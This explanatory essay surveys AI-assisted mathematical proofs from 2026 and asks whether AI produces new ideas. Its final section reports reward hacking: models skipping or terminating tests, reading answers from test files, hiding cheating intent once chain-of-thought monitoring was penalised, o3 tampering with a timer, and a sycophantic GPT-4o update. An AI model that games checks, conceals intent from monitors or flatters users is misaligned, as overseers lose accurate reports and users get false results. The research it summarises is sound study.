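Within months, in October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the full hypothesis, among more than 370 other results. Mathematicians had previously shown only that the zeros were less than 1/2 from the line, and the new proof reduced this bound to 3/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof relies on hidden connections between existing concepts, although specialists had expected it to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

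On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge said he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that he said left him in awe.

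The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about polynomials. That argument uses a function that is zero at certain points with high multiplicity, meaning that several of its derivatives are zero there too. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from another part of number theory. It suggested making the chain about $\sqrt{X}$ links long for a sum over numbers up to $X$. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method were both already in the literature, but Alpöge expected a chain of that length to astonish other mathematicians.

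The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and confirming the result with a second, independently written checker. His 265-page guide, still a draft, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical language but doesn't yet prove them. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. Until they do, judgements of the proof's originality must rest largely on Alpöge's description.

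### Old tools and new ideas

Some AI-assisted searches set records in 2026 with existing methods. An elliptic curve is a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches found new curves that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

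OpenAI's model used a new method to prove a result about colouring the plane. The problem is to find how many colours are needed so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that four aren't enough by finding a network of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's model proved that five aren't enough either. It showed that any colouring with five colours would imply another one with a certain regularity, and that no such regular colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings since at least 1981, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, at first assumed that the model had searched for a larger network.

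The best candidate for a new concept is in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones specialists had been using, but she suspected that a more natural code would work.

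In another case, OpenAI's model proved a result that contradicted what many experts believed. The time needed to multiply two large $n \times n$ matrices with the best possible method grows roughly as $n^\omega$. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that $\omega$ was 2, but the model proved that it is 9/4. A system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have answered 2.

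Similar results from different companies suggest that no single laboratory's training method was essential. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson thought the two proofs looked similar, and both end with diagonalisation, a technique from the nineteenth century. The similarity may come from the literature both models were trained on, the general approach to training, or earlier results that made the next step easier to find.

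OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in December, also relied on existing tools. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into a sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. According to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, one of the papers distinguishes its counterexamples from the ordinary sphere with Khovanov homology, from knot theory, while the Lean proof uses a count of "monopoles" from gauge theory. The Lean proof covers one counterexample, but the papers claim infinitely many (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

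Most human mathematics also proceeds by combining known ideas. Gasarch (2026) makes this point ironically in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, writing that AI merely combines known ideas and explains them badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and explain them well. A definition of discovery that excludes proofs joining familiar tools in unexpected ways would also exclude many celebrated human proofs. The AI proofs are still weak evidence of transformational creativity, except perhaps for the strange code, which specialists haven't yet had time to digest.

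### When no program can check the answer

All these results involve proofs, and a proof is either valid or not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, says in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test".

A reliable checker makes a visible difference even within mathematics. According to Aaronson, by 20 November 2026 nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, but several results without one had been retracted. The comparison isn't controlled, and the results that were easiest to formalise may also have been the most secure. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Gasarch worries about this more than about bugs in the checker, and Rubinstein's check therefore includes an explanation of why the five Lean theorems state the hypothesis correctly.

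People had also done part of the evaluation in advance. A model that chooses to work on the Riemann hypothesis relies on more than 160 years of agreement that the question is important. Most research has no agreed list of important questions and no program that can identify a good answer.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks of this kind from its own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm, averaged 65% of that standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

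The last two faults are failures of evaluation, and reusing existing ideas is a failure of variation. Relying on a first attempt could be either, because a model that can't detect the flaws in its draft is unlikely to write another.

The TASTE benchmark isolates evaluation more cleanly. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it, so greater skill at proving theorems did not visibly improve their judgement of proposals. However, the experts' opinions are an imperfect standard, as the confidence that $\omega = 2$ shows, and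 a model could lose marks for a correct judgement that experts have not yet reached.

Judgement was also weak in the search for the two-thirds bound, although the final proofs were easy to check. The coordinator pointed both successful agents in the wrong direction, and one referee gave the bound only about a 40% chance of being correct. The session still succeeded because a wrong forecast wasted only some computation and could be corrected by a valid proof. This supports the view that evaluation is now scarcer than generating ideas, provided that evaluation includes judging which unfinished idea deserves more work. When a program can check the ideas, good ideas are scarcer, as the three hours spent finding a five-line argument suggest.

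### Learning to pass the test instead of doing the task

Even a formal checker may have bugs that a model could exploit. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use bugs in Lean to "prove" something false, though he sees no sign that this has happened. The unit tests used to reward models for programming are much easier to exploit.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a reasoning model trained by RL on programming tasks. The model found two ways to get credit without passing the tests, which were to end the program before all the tests had run and to make the system skip them. Because these tricks worked on nearly every task, RL made them common until OpenAI fixed the faults that allowed them. Other exploits were specific to a task, such as extracting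 the expected answers from the test files.

Nobody had demonstrated these tricks as solutions to the tasks, but the model had almost certainly seen their components in pretraining, since ordinary programming manuals include commands for ending a program or skipping a test. The model also often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, so it was applying an idea that people had already described. RL added the information that these tricks earned rewards in this particular system, which no earlier text could have contained.

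OpenAI then tried penalising reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model eventually learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Ofria's digital organisms had similarly passed his test by copying slowly while it was running. In both cases, selection removed only the behaviour that the filter could detect. Training produced the concealment in the sense that the penalty made hidden cheating score better than open cheating. It is less clear that the behaviour was new, since human writing contains many examples of people hiding what they are doing.

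In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic continued training a pretrained model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then used RL on tasks where those methods worked. During RL, the model learned to use the methods that the documents had only described. It also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks, a case of emergent misalignment.

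A description of an exploit in the training data can greatly shorten the wait for the first success in RL. With 768 attempts per training step, raising the exploit's success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the average wait from about 1,300 steps to about two. The exploit is then new in the model's behaviour, but the data already described it and RL has only made it frequent.

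Released models also exploit flaws in their scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, the task was to make a program faster, and o3 altered the timer instead. The rate was below 1% on a broader set of tasks, where the model generally couldn't see how METR would calculate the score. METR tested only the finished model, so its results can't show when o3 learned this behaviour, though RL with imperfect tests is a likely cause.

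Training can also favour unintended behaviour when people supply the score. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the influence of the reward that kept flattery in check. In the 2026 experiment in which a language model judged solutions to school mathematics problems, RL likewise favoured errors that the judge accepted. Flattery and plausible mistakes are both common in human text, so these are clearer examples of training sharpening existing behaviour than of it inventing new behaviour.

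Digital evolution had already shown that systems can find exploits without training on human text. A language model's exploit is most likely to be an invention if it depends on a fault that existed only in that model's training environment. Even then, the model may have found the fault by reading the code and applying ordinary debugging skills. To tell the difference, researchers would need to search the pretraining text for the exploit and sample the base model in the same environment, preferably before RL first rewarded the exploit.
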